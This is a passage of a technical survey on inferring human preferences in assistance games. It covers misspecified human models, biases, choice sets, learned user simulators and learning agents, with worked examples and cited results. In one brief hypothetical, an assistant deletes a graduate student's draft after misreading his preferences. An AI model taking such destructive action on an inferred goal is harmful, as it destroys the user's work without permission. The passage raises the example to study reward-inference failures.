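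A smaller error can cause the same problem. If the assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.901, a reward of 99 for each year in town and 999 for leaving can fit her behaviour, and it still favours the move. However close the assumed factor is to the true one, the error will lead to bad advice if the gains and losses are large enough.

The same happens when the assistant is wrong about what actions lead to. Suppose it thinks a woman's bids for a house succeed 50% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. If the reward is 1,000 for success and −1,000 for failure, the assistant calculates an average reward of zero, but the true average is 200.

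Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how large such errors are. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. To calculate it, they remove the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking, then scale what is left to the same size. They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, as long as the person's actions affect what happens next. The same holds for any error about where actions lead.

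Even with a corrected model of the person, the assistant cannot rely on the reward it inferred once conditions change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that after any change in the discount factor or the effects of actions, the rewards that fit the person's earlier behaviour include some that are as different from each other as two rewards can be.

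### Nearly identical behaviour, opposite preferences

Skalse and Abate also consider a person whose policy is always close to the one the model predicts. They prove that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1, however close the two policies are. The result covers both the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models.

In the cups example, a woman who barely prefers tea might reach left with probability 0.501, and one who barely prefers coffee with probability 0.499. They have opposite preferences but behave almost identically, so even with a perfect model, an assistant would need about a million reaches to tell them apart. A tiny flaw in the model could lead the assistant to infer the opposite preference.

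This result is often less serious than it sounds. The distance doesn't depend on how strongly someone cares, so confusing these two women gives the largest possible error, even though bringing the wrong drink would matter very little to either of them. But the assistant may not know that they care so little, because someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly also reaches left about half the time. The model's tolerance of a wrong β doesn't help with such a person, because her behaviour barely shows which drink she prefers.

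### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They give the assistant the form of the reward, and it estimates only the parameters θ, choosing the values that make the observed actions most likely. They measure the error in the human model by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the human's real policy. This divergence is high when the model gives low probability to actions she often takes.

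Hong and colleagues begin with an example in which a small error in the assumed model of a human leads to a large error in the inferred preferences. Someone sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. She wants low settings if θ is near 0 and high ones if it is near 1. An assistant sees her choose a single setting at the top of the dial and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that when θ is near 0, she is a billion times more likely than she would otherwise be to choose a setting in a tiny interval around that one. If the interval is narrow enough, her policy is as close to the assumed one as we like, yet the inferred θ is wrong by almost the whole range. They prove that something similar is possible for any set of observations whenever actions are continuous.

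In this construction, the human departs from the assumed model in a narrow interval containing the setting the assistant happened to observe. That setting is her single most likely choice, but the interval is so narrow that she would rarely choose anything in it. The construction therefore proves that closeness between the policies is not enough for a guarantee, but it gives little reason to expect such failures in practice.

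To get a guarantee, Hong and colleagues assume that both the real and the assumed policies are *strongly log-concave* in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, is a curve with a single peak that bends downwards at least at some minimum rate $c$. If θ is how much someone likes chocolate, for example, she can't switch to chocolate as θ rises and later switch back to vanilla. Under this assumption,

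$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the estimate, $\theta^*$ the true value, $\tilde\pi$ the assumed policy and $\pi^*$ the real one. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. If her behaviour hardly depends on $\theta$, $c$ is small and the bound is weak.

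The assumption can fail even in simple cases. Hong and colleagues give the example of a nine-square grid where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown when the assumption holds, and that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing any preference. Two reward functions with tiny values can also be close together yet rank everything in opposite orders.

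Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes, by

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. This seems to contradict the theorem that no error in the discount factor is safe, but the two results make different assumptions about the reward. The bad advice in the house example came from large gains and losses that cancelled out in her behaviour. Hong and colleagues assume that only one θ fits, which leaves no room for such combinations. The bound is also loose. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it comes to 500, which rules out almost nothing.

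Their experiments are better evidence that moderate errors can be harmless. In one, a simulated person either crosses a grid with lava to reach a goal of unknown value or settles for a nearer reward worth 1. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were too impatient. In both cases, the error in the goal's inferred value stayed small when the person's policy was close to the assumed one.

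Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to land a simulated spacecraft, and trained a policy to imitate them. The pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The assistant had to infer the position of the landing pad. It was given a series of models that mixed expert piloting with the imitated human policy, and its estimate improved as the share of the human policy grew. But each step moved the model directly towards the truth, which real progress in psychology may not do, and the assistant had to infer only one number.

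### A known bias can help

Biased people are not always harder to understand than rational ones. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases, because nobody could check a reward inferred from a real person against the true one. Each bias changes one part of the calculation a rational person uses to value her actions.

In one test, a person walks on a five-by-five grid of ice. She moves in the direction she intends with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to one side. Falling into a hole lowers her reward by 10. Two other squares each give a reward between 0 and 4, and the assistant has to work out how much each is worth to her. In some positions next to the hole, a rational person steps away from it whichever reward is larger, so the assistant learns nothing about the two rewards from her step. An optimist in the same position goes straight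 for the larger reward, up for the upper square and down for the lower one, so an assistant that knows she is an optimist can tell from her step which she prefers.

Chan and colleagues model optimism by changing the probability of each outcome $s'$ to

$$P^{\omega}(s'\mid s,a)\;\propto\;P(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp\big(\omega\,[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')]\big)$$

A higher ω makes good outcomes seem more likely to the human. In the example, ω is 3.16, which is extreme. If a step has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 4 and a 10% chance of one worth −10, a human with this ω puts the chance of the bad outcome below one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

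A broader test used 20 random environments, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. Given enough data, seven of the eight departures from perfect rationality led to better inference than perfect rationality did, at some strength of the departure. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. After 30 observed steps, optimism with an ω of 3.16 gave the best results.

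In a driving simulation, an assistant learned more about how much drivers valued speed when the drivers were short-sighted. Each driver put one of four equally likely weights on speed, so an assistant that learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The assistant's log loss was 1.383 with drivers who planned seven steps ahead, because they all merged in much the same way. It fell to 0.690 with drivers who planned only three steps ahead, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

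These gains depend on the assistant knowing about the bias. When the assistant assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, it often did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. On the ice, for example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The assistant then concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her.

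A rough model was often enough to avoid this. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength usually worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so did assuming one form of short-sightedness when the human had another. This fits the results of Hong and colleagues. Again, the assistant was choosing from a short list of possible rewards.

### Options she never considered

An assistant can misread a person's sensible choice if it is wrong about which options she noticed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't see the cheaper, larger pack beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

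As with the cups, more observations only make the robot more confident. Her purchases are no evidence of which pack she prefers, since she saw only the flashy one. But if the robot starts out undecided and assumes that she picks the pack she prefers with probability 0.8, then after ten purchases it puts the odds that she prefers the flashy one at more than a million to one.

Freedman and colleagues tested different mistakes of this kind on four grids with lava, where a simulated human demonstrated the best path she had considered. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew which paths she had considered, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

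| Paths the robot thinks she considered | Did she consider the best path? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of those she did | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of those she did, and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of those she did, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of those she did, and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of those she did, and others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes made no difference to what the robot did. The figures in the first two rows cancel exactly. If she would choose the same path from either set, swapping her real set with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero if the two sets are equally likely to be the real one.

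A few cases with very high regret account for the average in the last row. The worst has a regret of 24.7. Such cases can happen when her choice is the worst of the options the robot thinks she had. In one case, she had considered only two long paths through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot compared it with shorter paths that crossed less lava and concluded that she liked both lava and long paths.

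Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people considered many options, since a large set is more likely to contain something worse than what they chose. This is reasonable when the person had several options in mind. It doesn't help in the peanuts example, where the robot's mistake was to assume that she had considered more options than she had.

### Options she cannot compare

A person's choices can also look noisy when she isn't making any mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who judges options by two standards and has no fixed way to trade between them. If one flat is lighter and another is quieter, she may be unable to say which is better. When she has to choose, she gives light a weight $w$ and quiet a weight $1-w$, and $w$ varies from one occasion to the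 next.

Suppose $w$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In each of the three rows below, the first flat is better than the second by 0.5 on average.

| First flat's advantage in light | First flat's advantage in quiet | How often she chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Always |
| 2 | −1 | 95% |
| 5 | −4 | 71% |

The two flats in the last row differ most in value of the three pairs, but an observer who assumes the same noise everywhere will conclude that they are nearly equal. If her average weighting is what she really wants, her most frequent choice is still the better flat, so the Boltzmann model tolerates this error by the weaker standard but not by the stronger one. Benavoli and colleagues would reject that assumption about her average weighting, because on their account she has no single ranking for the assistant to find.

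They argue that the usual way of training chatbots has this flaw, because it makes people pick one of two answers even when they can't compare them. The assistant may then overrule people too readily. In their version of the assistance game, leaving a decision to a person is never the best choice for an assistant that is certain what she wants and assumes she makes random mistakes.

They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and having the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that if the person is rational, no alternative is then better than deferring to her by all of her standards. A questionnaire can easily offer that answer, but an assistant that learns from everyday behaviour will rarely see it, because people often have to choose between options they can't compare, such as two flats when they need somewhere to live.

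## A human model learned from data

If every ready-made model of human behaviour is wrong somewhere, the assistant could instead try to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out when behaviour is the only data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two kinds of extra information that might make it possible.

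They give the example of a graduate student who misses a deadline because he underestimated the work. An assistant that instead attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for immediate pleasure may infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

### Pinning down the planner

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in similar surroundings. This is a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks, but it still doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

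The planner they learn is a neural network that takes a map $w$ and a reward $R$ and returns a policy. Its structure imitates a standard planning method that works out the value of each square by looking one step further ahead each time. Call the network $f_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable weights, and let $L$ measure how badly its output matches the person's real policy. If some rewards are known, learning takes two steps:

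$$\min_{\phi}\sum_i L\big(f_\phi(w_i,R_i),\pi_i\big),\qquad\text{then}\qquad \min_{R}\,L\big(f_\phi(w,R),\pi\big)$$

The first step keeps the known rewards fixed and adjusts the planner until it reproduces the person's behaviour. The second keeps the planner fixed and adjusts the unknown reward. This works because the network is *differentiable*, meaning a computer can calculate how a small change in the reward would change the predicted policy.

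If no rewards are known, the method starts by training the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. The planner isn't constrained to stay close to optimal in this second step, but it starts there and tends to change little.

### Twelve simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. They simulated six kinds of people. One was optimal, and one planned only a few steps ahead. Two overvalued immediate rewards, but one gave in to temptation while the other foresaw it and took a detour. The last two underestimated or overestimated the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a noisy version, for a total of twelve simulated people. Both methods received 8,000 complete policies for each person, and the known-rewards method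 also received the rewards behind 7,000 of them.

The baselines were the same network trained to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, without adaptation, and an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour. The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by optimising the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages the results over the six people without noise and the six with it.

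| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. But Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed, because they thought the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network "dwarfed" this benefit. When the person acted optimally, the exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, while the network that learned from known rewards recovered only 87%. They concluded that assistants would need a middle ground between learning from data and using what we already know about human biases.

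The paper's conclusion fits the simulated people who made no random mistakes better than those who did. When the simulated people also made random mistakes, the exact planner recovered only about half the reward, and both learning methods did far better. Real people make random mistakes too, though probably not in the tidy way the simulated people did.

Joint training needed the near-optimal start and recovered only about 3% of the reward without it. Yet the version without it was better at predicting people's actions after the walls had moved. For the optimal person, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. It had found a planner and reward that together reproduced the behaviour, but the reward was useless on its own.

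### From behaviour straight to reward

This was an early result, and neural networks have improved since. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. In the mazes, it recovered nearly all the reward for every simulated person and always did at least as well as the known-rewards method. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the older method lost accuracy because it learned a planner first and then worked backwards through it.

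A reward can be inferred even from behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place, but the demonstrations only showed an arm reaching towards that place. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. Systematic errors did little harm as long as each goal led to different behaviour. For example, an arm that always reaches for the mirror image of its goal reveals as much about the goal as one that reaches for it directly.

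Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a network that can represent the answer, the inferred reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. If the town lover and the country lover behave identically, and town lovers were three times as common in the training data, the method will give three-quarters of the weight to the town lover's reward. This is the best guess available, but it will be wrong for every country lover. The proof also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. The training examples must come with known rewards, which these experiments took from a simulator.

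### Why labelled goals help

The same idea works with people if someone tells them what to do and then watches them do it. Suppose we don't know whether the woman with the cups reaches left for tea or left for coffee. If we ask her to fetch tea ten times and she reaches left eight times, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that left means tea. We can then go back to watching her ordinary mornings and infer which drink she wants. More generally, if we know the goal θ behind each action, we can estimate her policy by counting:

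$$\hat\pi_H(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{\text{times she took action } a \text{ in situation } s \text{ with goal } \theta}{\text{times she was in situation } s \text{ with goal } \theta}$$

We can put this policy directly into Bayes' rule, so her planner no longer matters. We can also see how she acts on goals other than her own.

Counting works when there are only two drinks to choose from, but nobody could watch people build every possible house. When there are many possible goals, a neural network has to generalise from the houses in its training data. This again assumes that people go about similar tasks in similar ways.

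### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues used labelled goals in their Minecraft building game. The building area is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. The target houses came from a collection of houses that other people had built freely in Minecraft, and the houses used for testing were not in the training set.

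The data on human behaviour came from recordings of five people over 18 sessions. Each person saw the target house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game and was told to build it quickly and efficiently. In half the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

They then compared eight human models. Two learned to score well without any human data. Three imitated the recorded players, using the sessions without a helper, the sessions with one, or both. The last three used piKL, which combines such an imitation model with a search for high-scoring moves. The table shows the two models that used no human data and the models that used all the sessions. *Cross-entropy* is lower when a model gives more probability to what people did.

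| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | Finished after 5 minutes | Finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-seeking, Boltzmann-like | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Score-seeking, with search | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The score-seekers built much faster than people and predicted them poorly. The imitator predicted individual moves best, but its small errors added up, so it fell far behind real builders. Adding the search made its predictions of individual moves slightly less accurate but brought its building pace close to that of people. This approach is very similar to the middle ground that Shah and colleagues recommended, since it combines data with the assumption that people are trying to finish the house.

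Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with piKL models performed best overall, and those trained with score-seeking models performed worst.

### Planning without the blueprint

The assistant's neural network makes four predictions from the history of the game: which moves are promising, how well the game will go from here, what the human will do next, and which type of block the blueprint has in each cell. The assistant uses these to simulate possible futures before it moves. In each simulation, it tries a move of its own and draws a human reply from its predictions. It then updates its guess about the house as if the human had really made that reply. It scores the step by averaging over the houses that remain possible:

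$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^A)=\sum_{\theta}R(s,a^H,a^A;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h')$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after the simulated step. If the assistant assigns probability 0.7 to an empty cell needing a plank, placing one is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. If the probability is 0.4, placing one is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so the assistant would do better to work elsewhere until the human has shown more of the design.

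A common reinforcement learning method that learns from the score alone did badly at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places are wrong, so it learns most easily to build nothing. Even after adjustments, the best assistant trained this way contributed only 7% of the house, compared with 27% for the assistant that predicts and plans.

With the piKL model as the simulated human, the planning assistant reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate first human players and then the expert helper saved only about four. Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice, then once alone and once with each of three helpers, in random order. People needed significantly fewer actions with the planning assistant than on their own. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared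 with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how the planning assistant learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

### A human without a memory

Laidlaw and colleagues model the human's policy as depending only on the current situation and her goal, so she ignores what the assistant did earlier. They cite an earlier result that some optimal human policy depends only on these two things. But whether this holds depends on what the situation includes. Suppose a woman wants one of four drinks and can communicate only through two touches, each on either the left or the right cup. If she remembers her first touch, she can use a different sequence for each drink. But the cups look the same both times, so she can't reliably signal all four drinks if her policy depends only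 on the cups and the drink she wants.

The simplification is harmless when the relevant past is still visible in the current situation. Suppose a blueprint shows either four stone corners or four wooden ones, with equal probability. A builder reads it correctly with probability 0.8 and then builds all four corners to match what she read. If she builds them in stone, the odds that the blueprint shows stone are 4 to 1, because she read it only once. A memoryless model can get this right because the first corner is still standing when she builds the second, and the training data will show that later corners match the first.

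Suppose she tells the assistant "stone" four times and builds nothing. Her words don't change the house, so a memoryless model treats them as four independent pieces of evidence and puts the odds at 256 to 1.

The same applies to the assistant's past behaviour. If the assistant has built a wall too high, she will want to remove the top row whenever she notices the mistake. But if it has twice knocked down her roof and she has repaired the damage, she may stop trusting it with any work, for a reason that isn't visible in the current state of the house.

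Laidlaw and colleagues found that removing memory from the imitator raised its cross-entropy from 1.89 to 2.13 for people building alone and from 1.99 to 2.12 for people with a helper. They therefore gave the human model a memory, which may also help it distinguish beginners from experienced players. Memory doesn't fully solve the problem of trust, because the only helper in the recordings was an expert. The human model could learn how people respond to a competent partner, but not how they respond to the mistakes of an assistant still in training.

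### Assigned goals and people's own goals

Data of this kind can identify how people pursue a goal that someone has given them. To help them with their own goals, an assistant also has to assume that

$$\pi_H^{\text{own}}(a\mid s,\theta)=\pi_H^{\text{assigned}}(a\mid s,\theta)$$

Nobody has proved this, and more data on assigned goals can't test it. The study with 16 people didn't test it either, because they were also copying a blueprint. Someone designing her own house may work in a different order or have no complete plan to follow.

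Some evidence from web searches suggests that the difference between assigned and self-chosen tasks matters. *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks* (Russell and Grimes) reports on 401 people who did a mixture of assigned and self-chosen searches in autumn 2005. They spent an average of 287 seconds on self-chosen searches and 154 on assigned ones, but made fewer distinct queries on the self-chosen searches (1.36 compared with 1.83) and used the back button twice as often. An assistant that had learned from the assigned searches might take this longer browsing as a sign that the search had failed.

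However, the two kinds of search also differed in content. A typical assigned task was to find the address of the nearest branch of a grocery chain, which suggests what to type and when to stop. One person searching for their own purposes chose to "find a leather jacket". A better test would give some people the goals that others had chosen for themselves, so that only the source of the goal differed.

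### Learned users for chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending their approach to chatbots, with messages as the actions and a written description of the task as θ. Researchers have since moved in this direction with language models, often by training assistants with simulated users.

Records of real chats have the opposite problem to the Minecraft data, because people are pursuing their own goals but nobody has recorded what those goals were. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They had another language model, GPT-4o, read each whole conversation and summarise what the user was trying to do. The trained model imitates users well, but its goal labels come from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. If someone asks for a diet plan and then for a cake recipe, the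 label depends on which request GPT-4o treats as a lapse from the user's real goal.

Even so, learning from real users seems to produce better assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small assistant with a user model learned from real chats, and another with a language model instructed to play a user. They then asked 283 people to compare the assistants on writing tasks. People preferred the copy trained with the learned user model to the original assistant 58% of the time. The copy trained with the role-playing model did no better than the original, at 51%. Suh and colleagues also inferred their goal labels from the conversations, and used those labels in the models that scored the assistant during training. The comparison with real people is therefore more convincing evidence,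 although these people picked their topics from a list.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds that language models playing the role of users are too cooperative, give all the information at the start, rarely seem unsure, and don't object when the assistant makes a mistake. But their goal is known with certainty, because the designer writes it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from a complete specification and hides parts of it from the assistant, which has to learn what to ask. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) generates a user's state of mind along with the conversation, then trains an assistant that sees only the conversation. In both cases the labels for the user's goal or state of mind are reliable, but the behaviour comes from a language model.

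Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build an assistance game of this kind. They include the whole conversation in the situation, which avoids the problem of a user without a memory. Their assistant lists several things the user might want and simulates her answer to a question under each. It asks the question only if the expected improvement in its help outweighs the trouble to her. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The user model is a role-playing language model, and they have not yet tested the assistant with real users. If real people give vaguer answers than the simulated ones, the assistant will overestimate what it can gain by asking.

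An assistant can also learn from human data without inferring goals. The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) writes the parts of a program that a language model finds predictable and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a learned user model must also stay realistic as training changes the assistant. Theirs learned from conversations people had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. As a check, they paired their trained assistants with a second user model, learned from later chats with other versions. The assistant trained with the original learned user still did best, scoring 83 out of 100, while the best of those trained with role-players scored 77. But the second user model had also learned from people talking to other assistants, so this check doesn't measure how people would change their behaviour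 once they got used to the new one.

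## A human who is still learning what is good

In an assistance game, the human normally knows θ from the start, but people often learn what they like only by trying things. Someone who has just moved to a new town can't know which café suits her until she has eaten in a few. An assistant that sees where she goes, but not how much she enjoys her lunch, has to infer her preferences partly from choices she made before she knew them.

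In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can learn by watching such a person. In each of $T$ rounds she chooses an action and sees her reward, which follows a function $R^*$ she doesn't know at first. The observer sees only her actions and has to guess $R^*$ in every round. In the simplest version there is only one situation, so, as with the cups, her choice doesn't change the situation she faces next.

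### Two kinds of learner

The observer has to assume something about how she learns. One option is to assume only that she does well in the long run. A *no-regret learner* satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R^*(a^*)-R^*(a_t)\big)\le f(T)$$

where $a^*$ is the best action, $a_t$ is the one she takes in round $t$, and $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. If $f(T)=\sqrt T$, for example, she loses at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and her average loss keeps shrinking. The assumption leaves open how she decides what to try.

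The other option is to assume that she becomes Boltzmann-rational. She chooses as a Boltzmann-rational person would if her current estimate of the rewards, $\hat R_t$, were correct, and she improves the estimate so that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\big|\hat R_t(a)-R^*(a)\big|\le f(T)$$

where $f(T)$ again grows more slowly than $T$. This rules out someone whose perception of outcomes stays distorted. Since β is fixed, she goes on making random mistakes even after her estimates have become accurate.

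Abdel Sadek and colleagues score the observer's guesses in three ways. The most lenient score measures only whether the action that looks best under the guess is a good one for the human. A stricter score measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy policies that the guess and the true reward would produce. The strictest compares the reward values themselves, up to a constant. Under each score, the observer succeeds if its total error grows more slowly than $T$.

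| What the observer has to match | No-regret learner | Learner who becomes Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|
| Her best action | Possible | Conjectured, with a specific bound |
| Her noisy policy | Impossible | Conjectured, with a specific bound |
| Her reward values | Impossible | Possible |

The observer can match a no-regret learner's best action by guessing in each round that the action she took last is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. Its losses are then the same as hers, one round later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first guess adds at most 1, so the total loss is at most $1+f(T)$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a corresponding bound of $|S|+f(T)$ for an environment with $|S|$ situations, where the observer copies her last action in each situation. This guarantee is modest, because an assistant that copies her can't help her do better than she does alone.

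### Two cafés

Suppose the newcomer has two places to eat, a bakery worth 1 to her and a canteen worth either 0 or 0.9. She tries each once and then goes to the bakery every day. She loses 1 in total if the canteen is worth 0, and 0.1 if it is worth 0.9. Her average loss goes to zero either way, so she is a no-regret learner in both cases, and she makes the same choices in both. An observer that guesses 0.45 for the canteen is wrong by 0.45 every day, and any other guess is worse in one of the two cases. Its total error therefore grows in proportion to $T$.

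Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general result with an even simpler learner, who takes the same action in every round. She has no regret under any reward function that ranks this action highest, but one might object that she was just lucky. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, give an example without this weakness. Their learner chooses at random for about $T^{2/3}$ of the $T$ rounds, then settles on whichever option has the best average so far. Over a million rounds, she spends 10,000 exploring. If there are two options, worth 1 and 0, she loses about 5,000 in reward by exploring, or 0.005 per round. Her average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the options are worth, but an observer learns nothing from her random choices and only which option she thinks is best from her later ones.

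The gap between the options matters on the day the bakery closes. Suppose the assistant can have the same lunch delivered from another branch, at a cost she would count as 0.5. Delivery leaves her with 0.5, so the assistant should order it if the canteen is worth 0 and send her to the canteen if it is worth 0.9. Thousands of lunches at the bakery don't help the assistant decide. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have this kind of problem in mind when they ask for a reward function that still leads to good behaviour in a new environment.

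An observer that could set up experiments would not necessarily do better. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study a player who repeatedly plays against a no-regret learner with unknown rewards. They describe two games that differ only in the learner's rewards, and prove that for any strategy the player uses, some no-regret learner will stop the player from doing well in both. Their learner may want to hide her rewards, unlike a person with a helpful assistant. But the result shows that the experiments in Amin and Singh's work depend on the person responding optimally to each new environment, which is a much stronger assumption than low regret in the long run.

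### When low regret is enough to narrow things down

Low regret reveals more if the observer knows what each alternative would have brought her. *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, an economics paper that appeared in 2015, uses this to estimate how much advertisers value the slots they bid for. The auction's rules are public, so an analyst can work out what any other bid would have won and cost. Suppose a bidder values an item at $v$ and has an average regret of at most $r$. For every alternative bid $z$,

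$$v\,\Delta x(z)-\Delta p(z)\le r$$

where $\Delta x(z)$ is how many more items per auction she would have won by always bidding $z$, and $\Delta p(z)$ is how much more she would have paid.

Suppose a higher bid would have won her 0.2 more items per auction and cost $0.10 more, and a lower bid would have won her 0.2 fewer and saved $0.08. If her regret is at most $0.01, then $v$ lies between $0.35 and $0.55. The analyst doesn't know her regret either, so the method gives a set of possible pairs of $v$ and regret $r$, which *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls the *rationalizable set*. Her value is partially identifiable, and the range narrows if we assume she has learned to bid well. We can't use this method for the cafés, because the unknown there is the value of the option she stopped choosing.

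### What her mistakes reveal

A learner who becomes Boltzmann-rational never stops going to the canteen. With a β of 1.39, she ends up choosing the bakery 80% of the time if the canteen is worth 0, but only 53% of the time if it is worth 0.9. An observer that knows β can therefore use what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the *averaging strategy*. It counts how often she has chosen each option and guesses the rewards that would make a Boltzmann-rational person choose with those frequencies. For two options, the estimated gap is

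$$\frac1\beta\ln\frac{\text{times she chose the first}}{\text{times she chose the second}}$$

Her early choices distort this estimate, but the distortion shrinks as she makes more choices. Suppose the canteen is worth 0, and she splits her first 100 lunches evenly before settling into her final habits. After 1,000 lunches she will have gone to the bakery about 770 times, which gives an estimated gap of 0.87. After 10,000 the estimate is 0.98, close to the true gap of 1.

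Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that once she has tried every option, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ the largest error in the guessed rewards is at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa_t}\left(\frac2\beta\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big(2|A|(T-1)/\epsilon\big)}{t-1}}+\frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}\right)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The term with the square root allows for chance in her choices, and the other allows for her own errors while learning. $\kappa_t$ is the probability of her rarest choice, either as observed so far or as it will be in the long run, whichever is smaller. If $f(t)$ grows like $\sqrt t$, the total error grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$.

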